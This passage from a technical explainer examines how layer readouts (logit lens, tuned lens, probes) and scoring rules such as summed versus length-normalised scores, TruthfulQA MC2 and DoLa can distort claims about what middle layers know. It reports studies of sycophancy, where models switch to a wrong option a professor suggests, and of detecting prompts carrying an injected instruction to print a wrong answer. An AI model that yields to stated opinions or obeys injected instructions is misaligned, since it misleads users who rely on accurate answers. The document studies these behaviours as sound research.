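Reporting the total probability of the listed options at each layer helps show what the accuracy measures. If the four letters share 0.98 of the probability at the output and 0.0004 at layer 20, the layer-20 score reflects the ranking of tokens with very low probability at that layer. To test whether the model could have stopped there and answered, the experimenter needs the strict rule.

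### Length counts for more in early layers

A layer that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives each of them a log-probability of $-\log 50{,}000$, or about −10.8 nats. A one-token option has a summed score of −10.8, and a three-token option has −32.5, so summing always favors the shortest option. The baseline for such a layer is therefore the accuracy of always choosing the shortest option, which may be well above or below one in four.

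The penalty for length shrinks as the model becomes surer of each token. In this invented example, the correct option has three tokens and a wrong one has a single token:

| Readout | Correct option, summed | Wrong option, summed | Summed rule picks | Correct, per token | Wrong, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform layer | −32.5 | −10.8 | Wrong | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| Middle layer | −27.0 | −10.5 | Wrong | −9.0 | −10.5 |
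| Output | −3.0 | −5.0 | Correct | −1.0 | −5.0 |

The middle layer makes each token of the correct option about six times as probable as the uniform layer does, but the summed rule still selects the wrong option, while length normalization selects the correct one. An accuracy curve based on summed scores would suggest that the answer emerges in the late layers. If the correct options in a dataset were usually the shortest, the summed rule would instead inflate the early layers' accuracy.

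A misread layer can lower the scores of longer options more than a uniform layer does. If it puts 0.99 of its probability on one irrelevant token and spreads the rest evenly, each remaining token gets a log-probability of about −15.4 nats, which is lower than it would get from a uniform layer.

Length normalization has its own bias toward longer answers, because their later tokens are often easy to predict. Suppose a middle layer gives " New" −10 nats, " York" −1 and " Boston" −8. Boston has the higher summed score (−8 against −11), but New York has the higher average (−5.5 against −8), largely because its second token is easy to predict. A prior-relative score should remove most of this advantage, since " York" is just as easy to predict after a neutral prompt.

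Temperature can't reorder single letters, but it can reorder options with several tokens. With logits $z$ and temperature $T$, the log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\log p_i = \frac{z_i}{T} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

The last term is the same for every letter. A longer option has one such term for each of its tokens, each from a different position, and changing the temperature affects these terms by different amounts.

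Suppose the probabilities at the first position are 0.50 for " New", 0.40 for " Boston" and 0.10 for one other token. After " New", the probabilities at the next position are 0.90 for " York" and 0.05 for each of two other tokens. New York then has a probability of 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, which is higher than Boston's 0.40. At a temperature of 2, " New" falls to 0.43, " Boston" to 0.38 and " York" to 0.68, so New York's probability is 0.29, which is lower than Boston's.

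A wrong temperature can therefore lower accuracy on multi-token options. In Phi-2, confidence changed over the last few layers while accuracy on answer letters stayed flat. With options written out in full, the same change in confidence could make accuracy differ between layers and be mistaken for a change in the model's knowledge.

### Two scores and some shortcuts in TruthfulQA

Many studies of truthfulness use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, intended it mainly for generated answers, which human judges rated. They also added a multiple-choice version that scores reference answers by their likelihood. Later work reports two main figures. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct option has a higher summed score than all the wrong ones. MC2 allows several true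 answers and measures their share of the probability:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} P(a \mid q)}$$

Suppose three true answers have probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, and two false ones have 0.005 and 0.001. The MC1 score for the question is zero, because a false answer has the highest probability. The MC2 score is 0.010/0.016, or 63%. A readout that made all five answers equally likely would score 60% on MC2, so the chance level depends on how many true and false answers each question has.

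MC2 is a share of probability rather than a share of right answers, so temperature affects it even when the ranking of the answers stays the same. Answer length also affects it. If a layer's readout is uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer that is one token shorter is 50,000 times as probable. MC2 is then close to 100% on a question if the shortest answer is true and close to zero if it is false.

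Lin and colleagues chose their questions in a way that creates another risk for layer comparisons. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. On the multiple-choice version, the models of the time mostly scored below chance. When a model's output scores below chance, a noisy layer readout looks better than the output because noise moves accuracy toward chance.

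Some of the options also contain clues to the right answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin explain that one shortcut is to pick the odd one out. This can work well for a model that sees the whole list, because many wrong options are paraphrases of each other. Their revised version gives only two options per question.

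A readout that scores each option separately can't compare the options in this way, but cues in their wording can still affect its scores. According to *Judging by the cover*, an undated project page at the University of Utah, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be slightly longer. If these negation rates applied independently to a pair of one true and one false answer, picking the one that opens with a negation, and guessing when both or neither do, would be right about 60% of the time. A layer that only makes "No" more likely would therefore gain accuracy without using any information about the subject.

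### DoLa and the reward for long answers

*DoLa* ("decoding by contrasting layers"; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a claim about depth can depend on the scoring rule. The method is based on the idea that late layers add factual knowledge. The paper illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible guess at every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, gains probability only in the later ones. Rewarding tokens whose probability rises between an early and a late layer should therefore favour factually correct ones.

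At each step, DoLa reads a set of earlier layers with the logit lens and selects the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token $v$ by

$$F(v) = \log \frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)},$$

where $q_N$ is the final distribution and $q_M$ is the earlier one. Tokens whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's are excluded, so that a very unlikely token can't win just because its probability has grown. This is close to a prior-relative score, with the early layer in place of the neutral prompt.

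Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA. The generated answers were rated by a version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose. Each cell gives the result with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Generated: truthful | Generated: truthful and informative | Generated: "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2% | 40.6 → 63.8% | 30.4 → 42.1% | 26.9 → 40.8% | 2.9 → 0.6% |
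| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9% | 43.3 → 64.9% | 38.8 → 48.8% | 32.4 → 44.6% | 6.7 → 2.1% |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5% | 49.5 → 62.3% | 62.5 → 56.4% | 31.7 → 49.1% | 38.1 → 8.2% |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1% | 46.9 → 64.6% | 50.2 → 54.3% | 34.8 → 49.2% | 19.1 → 4.8% |

DoLa raises every model's MC2 score by 13 to 23 points but hardly changes the MC1 scores of the three larger models. Chuang and colleagues consider MC1 less stable because it counts only the top answer. With DoLa, the 33B model's generated answers became less truthful but scored much higher on the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. Ordinary decoding had often produced "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, and DoLa mostly replaced it with real answers.

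*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for much of the multiple-choice gain. The original evaluation summed $F$ over the tokens of each answer as though it were a log-probability. Log-probabilities are never positive, but the values of $F$ were, so each extra token raised an answer's score instead of lowering it, and the longest answer had an advantage. A final softmax turns $F$ back into probabilities and removes this advantage.

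To check the explanation, Da Silva and colleagues produced the same bias without contrasting any layers. They shifted the ordinary final logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. A ten-token answer then gets 200 extra points and a five-token answer gets 100. (With a softmax, the constant would cancel out.) These are the MC2 results for six of their ten models:

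| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | No contrast, 20 added per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 40.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6% | 39.5% | 61.2% | 51.9% |

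In most of these models, rewarding length gives about the same MC2 as the uncorrected version of DoLa. With the softmax in place, DoLa still helps Llama 7B and Pythia but has almost no benefit for the other four. On FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the correct completion of a passage from several options, DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 58% to 63% but lowered Pythia's from 51% to 48%. The other models' accuracy changed by no more than about a point. Da Silva and colleagues add that two earlier groups tried DoLa on fine-tuned models and found little or no benefit.

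The length reward may also explain why MC2 rose so much more than MC1 in the original results. MC2 has several true answers per question, so the longest answer is more likely to be true.

Da Silva and colleagues also looked for the layer pattern that DoLa depends on. With the logit lens, the correct and incorrect answer tokens both had low probabilities in the early layers and started to rise at the same layer. The effect on DoLa follows from its formula. For a correct token $c$ and an incorrect token $w$,

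$$F(c) - F(w) = \log\frac{q_N(c)}{q_N(w)} - \log\frac{q_M(c)}{q_M(w)}.$$

If the early layer gives the two tokens equal probability, the last term is zero and DoLa ranks them as the final output does. The contrast changes their order only if the early layer gives one of them a high enough probability relative to the other, and it improves the order only if that token is wrong.

This doesn't fully explain the results. The plots include Llama 7B and Pythia, the two models that gained, and Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that distinguished the models DoLa helped from the others. The logit lens may also be inaccurate at early layers, in which case the shared rise could mark where answers become readable rather than where the model computes them.

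The length error doesn't affect the generated answers, because DoLa applies a softmax when it generates text. Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat the test of these answers because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 models needed to rate them. The original gains in generation therefore still stand for the four LLaMA models, but they are weak evidence about other model families.

### The same candidates, scored inside and outside

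A cleaner design keeps the candidate answers and the accuracy measure fixed and changes only the source of the scores. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) uses this design to test whether models hold more factual knowledge in their hidden states than they express. For each question, it pairs every correct candidate with every incorrect one. Its measure $K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher. $K$ resembles the AUROC but is computed within a single question, so giving higher scores to all the candidates for easy questions doesn't raise it.

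The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model labeled each answer as correct or incorrect.

Three of the scores use only output probabilities. The first is the probability of writing the answer, $P(a \mid q)$, and the second is its length-normalized form, $P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$. For the third, the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer and record the probability that it replies "True". The internal score comes from a linear probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the hidden state. Here are Gemma's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name overlaps with that of a BMW engine:

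| Candidate | Correct | Probability | Length-normalized | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
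| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Length normalization makes the result worse here because it puts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". The probe ranks every pair correctly, even though it gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, which would count as "incorrect" under a cut-off of 0.5.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The best output score was always the probability of "True", and the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

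A 40% gap in $K$ came with a much smaller gain in accuracy when Gekhman and colleagues also used each score to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 21.2% with ordinary decoding, 22.3% when choosing by probability, and 23.7% when choosing by the probe. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe's average rose to 32.0%, so many of the correct answers it can recognize never appear among the model's own answers.

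The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect, while the output scores involved no such training. Part of the probe's advantage may come from those labels, although the researchers kept the facts in the test questions out of its training data. The study used one wording per question and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on every layer and kept the one that did best on separate questions. Their result therefore compares hidden states with outputs, and doesn't show that a middle layer holds more than the last one. An experimenter could test that by training identical probes on layer 16 and the last layer, and reporting $K$ for both on the same candidates.

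## Translators trained to reproduce the final output

The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's own final output, so it doesn't need answers labelled as correct or incorrect, unlike the probe that Gekhman and colleagues used. This training makes it better than the logit lens at predicting what the model is about to output. It also means that the tuned lens's readout of a middle layer can repeat the model's mistakes even when the layer holds the right answer.

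### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens adds one step to the logit lens. Before the normalization, it multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a learned vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens:}\quad q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

A map of this form is affine. Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator and train a separate one for each layer while keeping the model fixed. In the Paris and Rome example, the matrix can undo a rotation and the vector can undo a constant offset.

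An experimenter could instead train a new output matrix for each layer, but in the largest GPT-2 this means learning about 80 million entries per layer, while a translator's matrix has about 2.6 million (1,600 × 1,600). Belrose and colleagues found that new output matrices needed more training steps and larger batches than translators, and often ended with worse perplexity.

Training adjusts each translator to minimize the average divergence between the final next-token distribution $p_L$ and the readout:

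$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_v p_L(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_L(v \mid x)}{q_\ell(v \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the text up to a given position, and the average runs over many positions. The target is the model's full distribution, including the small probabilities of unlikely tokens, not the token that actually comes next in the text.

The training text is ordinary prose and code, taken where possible from the validation set that the model's developers held back during training. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Each translator initially leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. An undertrained tuned lens is therefore still partly a logit lens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

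They tested the tuned lens on 16.4 million tokens per model. It had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less of the token bias described earlier.

### Does the model use the same information?

A trained readout might rely on features of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the hidden state that most influence the tuned lens. They measured a direction's influence by erasing it, which meant setting the state's component along it to its average value, and recording how much the lens's output distribution changed. After finding the most influential direction, they repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

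They then erased each direction from the hidden states of the running model and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the final output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the final output.

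In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's readout and the model's final output change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The changes in the readout and the final output were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

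These tests show that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses, which is an advantage over many probes. They don't show that the lens's output matches what a layer would produce by itself. Suppose the later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the translator has learned to do the same. Erasing the direction that carries the right answer would then affect the lens and the model alike, and the lens would pass both tests.

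Training history provides a more independent check. For each question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the readout's top answer stopped changing, and the point in Pythia 12B's training after which the model's answer stopped changing. If hard questions need more layers and more training, the two should be positively correlated. With the tuned lens, they were on all 11 tasks, and the correlation was higher than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, it was 0.16 with the tuned lens and 0.35 with the logit lens. The check measures only when an answer stops changing, whether or not the answer is correct.

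Translators trained on a base model can also be used on versions of it that were trained further, or fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, then used both to read Vicuna. On general text, the LLaMA lens diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than Vicuna's own lens did. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

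### The best possible translator predicts the average output

The training objective has a simple solution if we allow the translator to be any function of the hidden state. Take all the prompts that lead to the same state $h$ at layer $\ell$, and let $\bar p(v \mid h)$ be the average final probability of token $v$ over those prompts. The part of the loss that depends on the translator is

$$-\sum_v \bar p(v \mid h)\,\log q(v \mid h).$$

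This sum is smallest when $q$ equals $\bar p$, because any other choice increases it by the divergence between the two, which is never negative. The best translator is therefore

$$q^*(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_L(v \mid x)\;\big|\;h_\ell(x) = h\,\big].$$

The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula. The translator's task is to predict the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong.

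Suppose that prompts about the capital of Australia all lead to the same state at layer 15, and that this state clearly encodes "Canberra". The later layers give "Sydney" an average probability of 0.8. They could do so in two ways:

| Final output | Accuracy of the output | Best translator at layer 15 | Accuracy of the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2 on every prompt | 0% | "Sydney" 0.8 | 0% |
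| "Sydney" for certain on 80% of prompts, "Canberra" for certain on the rest | 20% | "Sydney" 0.8 | 0% |

Layer 15 holds the right answer in both rows, but the readout gives the wrong one every time. In the bottom row, the later layers appear to improve the answer by 20 points. A probe trained on true capitals would read "Canberra" from the same state.

Belrose and colleagues present this choice of target as an advantage, because training does not reward translators for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. The choice suits studies of how the model arrives at its output, but it is a drawback when checking whether a middle layer had the right answer before the model produced a wrong one.

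The example assumes that several prompts share one hidden state. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same one. An unrestricted translator could, in principle, learn the final output for each state separately. It would reproduce the final output perfectly from the first layer whose states identify the prompt, and its accuracy would be the same at every layer after that. So a tuned lens can reveal differences between layers only because its translators are too simple to finish the model's computation.

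### What an affine translator can't imitate

An affine translator applies the same matrix to every prompt. It can learn that the later layers usually turn "Canberra" into "Sydney", but it has trouble with a change that happens only on some prompts.

Suppose a model labels statements as true or false, and a middle layer holds two numbers along separate directions. The number $t$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The number $c$ is +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for a prompt with false demonstrations. The later layers produce the correct answer on ordinary prompts and the opposite answer after false demonstrations, so the final answer is "True" whenever $tc$ is positive.

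An unrestricted translator can compute this product. An affine one can only produce log-odds of the form $\alpha t + \beta c + \gamma$ (leaving normalization aside), and no choice of constants reproduces the product. If half of the statements are true in each kind of prompt, the best choice sets $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to zero. The translator's output then doesn't depend on the demonstrations, and it gives the correct label a probability of $1 - r$ on every prompt, where $r$ is the share of training prompts on which the later layers reverse the answer.

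The table shows the probability of the right label on a prompt with false demonstrations:

| Share of training prompts with a reversed answer | Final output | Unrestricted translator | Affine translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the first two rows, the affine translator gives the layer's own answer, which still disagrees with the final output. In the last row, the translator has learned the reversal and applies it to ordinary prompts too, so it would give wrong answers to ordinary questions where both the layer and the final output are correct.

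A translator generally passes on an error that the later layers make often and consistently on its training text. A popular misconception could meet both conditions, since people repeat it in ordinary text. False demonstrations are much rarer. If one token in a million came at the end of a prompt with false demonstrations, a translator's 65 million training tokens would include about 65 examples, far too few to affect the matrix.

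The disagreement between the readout and the final output may disappear even if false demonstrations are rare in the training text. If the middle layer has already computed the product $tc$ and stored it along a third direction, an affine translator can read the reversed answer directly. Both answers can then be read from the state, and the translator's training text determines which one the lens gives. An experimenter can look for this by training a second translator on prompts with false demonstrations and testing it on new questions. If it gives the model's wrong answers where the general translator gives right ones, the layer contains both answers.

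A disagreement can also persist because the last position doesn't yet contain the information that determines the output. In the experiments on persuasion by Sun and colleagues, an attention head in layer 17 brought the chosen option to that position. A translator at layer 10 can't predict a choice that depends on information elsewhere in the prompt, so it predicts the average output for similar states. Where its answers differed from the model's, they would be guesses. If the output scores below chance, such guesses look more accurate than the output, as they do with the logit lens.

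Training a tuned lens to reproduce the final output makes each layer look more like that output than it is. If a middle layer read through a tuned lens still ranks answers better than the output does, that is stronger evidence of a real difference than the same result from a logit lens, because the tuned lens was trained to remove such differences.

With a fine-tuned model, a lens trained on the base model can be compared with one trained on the fine-tuned model. The base model's lens wasn't trained on the fine-tuned model's outputs, so it can't have learned an error that only fine-tuning introduced. The difference between the two lenses on Vicuna is small, but it is an average over ordinary text and chat, and the difference could be large on a few kinds of prompt.

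Some evidence suggests that tuned-lens readouts remain distinctive on rare prompts. Belrose and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer at every layer of Pythia 12B, then used the recordings from normal prompts to detect prompts with an injected message telling the model to print a wrong answer. On BoolQ, one detection method reached an AUROC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same method reached 0.64 with the tuned lens and 0.70 with the logit lens. But the recordings include the late layers, where the model's answer may already have changed, so these results don't show that the early layers kept the right answer.

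### When the final output is a good target, and when it isn't

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a stated opinion at the expense of accuracy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which a Stanford professor suggested a wrong option. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer immediately, it switched to the suggested option on 84% of the objective questions it had previously answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each switched on about 50%.

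To follow this tendency through the layers, they trained a tuned lens for each model on general text. They chose it over the logit lens partly because its objective keeps the readout close to the model's final decision. At each layer, they subtracted the logit of the sycophantic option from the logit of the option the model had chosen without the hint. They read these logits after "Therefore, the best answer is (", the correct position for a letter answer.

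In Qwen2.5, without the hint, the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose steeply. With the hint, the difference at the last layer already favored the sycophantic option before the model had written anything. Feng and colleagues also read the layers at ten points in the written reasoning. On questions where reasoning corrected the answer, the difference shifted from favoring the sycophantic option to favoring the original one as the reasoning progressed.

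Feng and colleagues ask how the model's own leaning develops, and the final output is a sensible target for that question. The same plots would be weak evidence on whether a middle layer still held the right answer. A difference near zero could mean that the layer favours neither option, that it encodes a chosen option but not yet its letter, or that the translator can't recover the choice. Feng and colleagues note that the late rise fits the findings of Wiegreffe and colleagues on how models assign letters. Hints from professors are presumably rare in the training text, so the translators probably didn't learn to imitate the switch, but Feng and colleagues don't test this.

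The final output is a poor target at positions where the model was not trained to produce anything useful. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models connected to an image encoder, which divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector that the language model processes like a token. They asked whether the hidden states at these positions could be read as words that describe the patch.

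They trained translators on about 1.15 million image positions and decoded each state into its five top words. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five related to the picture, and its verdicts matched human ones in 84% of 1,020 test cases. The table gives the percentage of image positions with a related word, averaged over layers:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
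|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

LatentLens, the paper's own method, compares the hidden state with stored hidden states from about three million image captions and returns the words whose states are most similar. It uses neither a translator nor the output matrix.

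The tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens in one pair and worse in the other three. A likely explanation is that its translators were trained to imitate the model's final output at each image patch's position, where nothing had trained the model to name the patch. These language models stayed frozen while a small connecting network learned to produce captions, and only the caption text counted towards its training loss. Unfamiliar training data can't be the reason, because the translators were trained on image positions.

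The results by layer fit this explanation. With OLMo-7B and CLIP, the translators raised the score at early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31, where the logit lens had worked well. Having less training data may also have contributed, since Belrose and colleagues used more than fifty times as many tokens. Either way, the gap between 25% and 72% shows how much of a state's content a tuned lens can miss when its translator predicts the model's output.

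### Other targets for a trained readout

Belrose and colleagues mention a similar method that Din and colleagues (2023) developed at the same time. It uses linear regression to predict the final hidden state from the middle one, then applies the output matrix. The best unrestricted predictor is again an average, here of the final hidden states, so it can also reproduce the model's errors. In the true-or-false example, the regression would multiply $t$ by $1 - 2r$, which is 0.998 when reversals occur on 0.1% of training prompts and −0.6 when they occur on 80%. The readout keeps the right answer in the first case and reverses every answer in the second.

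Averaging hidden states and averaging probabilities can still give different answers. Suppose that the final log-odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" are −1 on 80% of the prompts that share a state and +9 on the other 20%. The average log-odds are +1, so the regression ranks "Canberra" higher. The average probability of "Canberra" is only 0.42, so the best tuned lens ranks "Sydney" higher. Regression also penalizes errors in every entry of the final state, including large ones that hardly affect the answer, whereas the tuned lens's objective penalizes only errors that change the output distribution.

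The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced, is not trained to match an output at all. Its matrix is the averaged effect of small changes described earlier:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

This average can also reflect common errors. In the true-or-false example, increasing $t$ pushes the final answer towards "True" on an ordinary prompt and towards "False" after false demonstrations. The average effect is again $1 - 2r$, which is negative if most prompts reverse the answer.

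An informal replication on two small GPT-2 models found that the logit lens ranked the model's own final prediction higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in one model and 22 of 23 in the other. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because the replication estimated its matrix from at most 150 passages, compared with about 1,000 in the original work. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less error to correct. Still, the result is a reason to compare the two lenses on each new model before relying on the more complicated Jacobian lens.

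Patchscopes, the method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt, needs no trained map. The second prompt might be a pattern such as "cat → cat, hello → hello, ?", with the hidden state inserted at the question mark so that the model repeats whatever the state represents. The later layers still run, but they no longer have access to the original text. An error caused by false demonstrations in that text therefore can't directly recur unless the inserted state already carries it. An error can still recur if the later layers replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" in any context. The later layers may also compute an answer that the state didn't contain, which would make the middle layer look more accurate than it is.

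### Probes trained on the right answers

A probe trained on true labels doesn't inherit errors from the model's final output, because its best prediction is the probability that each answer is correct given the hidden state. Such probes are older than the lenses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they were popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer contained information such as word class or sentence length.

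The drawback is that the probe may learn the task itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the experimenter gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The hidden states can't contain these labels, so a high score means the probe has memorized which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points. One that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points, so it is better evidence about the hidden states, although its accuracy on the real task is lower.

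For factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues took a similar precaution by testing on facts absent from the training data. Neither precaution rules out a probe that combines pieces of information the model has not yet combined. If a layer holds the numbers 3 and 4 along separate directions, a linear probe can add them and output 7 before the model has added them. The probe that recovered counts at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B may have done something like this. To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, the experimenter has to change that part of the hidden state and see whether the output changes. When Wong and colleagues did this at the line break after the options, the answer hardly changed.

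Other classifiers use a different label, which is whether the model's own answer is correct. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers of this kind on six models. Some of them received features from the logit lens or the tuned lens at every layer, such as how spread out the distribution was and how highly it ranked the token that the model went on to write. Others received the hidden state of a single layer at the first token of the answer. These are the AUROC values for separating right answers from wrong ones, for the three models with a publicly available tuned lens:

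| Model | Questions | Logit-lens features | Tuned-lens features | Hidden state, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.740 |
| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.631 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.647 |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.576 |

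The tuned lens never outperformed the logit lens here. Liu and colleagues suggest that its translators only shift and scale the hidden states, which adds no information about correctness. The result may also depend on their use of random forests, which learn a cut-off for each feature and can therefore compensate for a constant bias in the logit lens.

None of these features involves the correct answer. A classifier could do well by detecting the model's uncertainty, and it would then flag a wrong "Sydney" even if the hidden states contained no sign of "Canberra". Knowing that the chosen answer is wrong identifies the right one when a question has two options. It leaves three candidates on a four-option MMLU question, and it leaves almost every other answer possible on an open question like those in TriviaQA.

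Liu and colleagues also report that, in every model, features from all the layers before the last gave a higher AUROC than features from the last layer alone. This compares dozens of layers with a single layer. When they trained a separate classifier for each layer on TriviaQA, the earlier layers did about as well as the later ones. The most useful individual features came from the final layer.

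## The false-demonstration experiments checked against these errors

Halawi and colleagues asked whether a model that repeats wrong labels from its prompt still has the right answer at an earlier layer. They used 14 text classification datasets, on subjects such as film reviews, hate speech and news topics. They also used a toy task called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words like "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. They tested eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them.

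Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples, followed by a question. In the main condition, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way. In a prompt about news topics, all the articles about world affairs might be labeled "Sports" and all the sports articles "Business". For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts, each with its own examples, and decoded every layer with the logit lens.

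With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered GPT-J's threshold-corrected accuracy by 28 points compared with right ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and an equal mixture of right and wrong labels lowered it by 12. GPT-J was copying the wrong labels, not only making more random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label the examples implied about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

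In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples had right or wrong labels. The two accuracies then diverged at nearly the same layer on most datasets (for GPT-J, between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two). After that, accuracy rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones, a drop that Halawi and colleagues call "overthinking".

### One large gain and two small ones

The headline result is that models answer better without their late layers. These are the average threshold-corrected accuracies over the 14 datasets for the three models that the researchers examined most closely:

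| Model | Layers kept | Wrong labels: full model | Wrong labels: late layers removed | Right labels: full model | Right labels: late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
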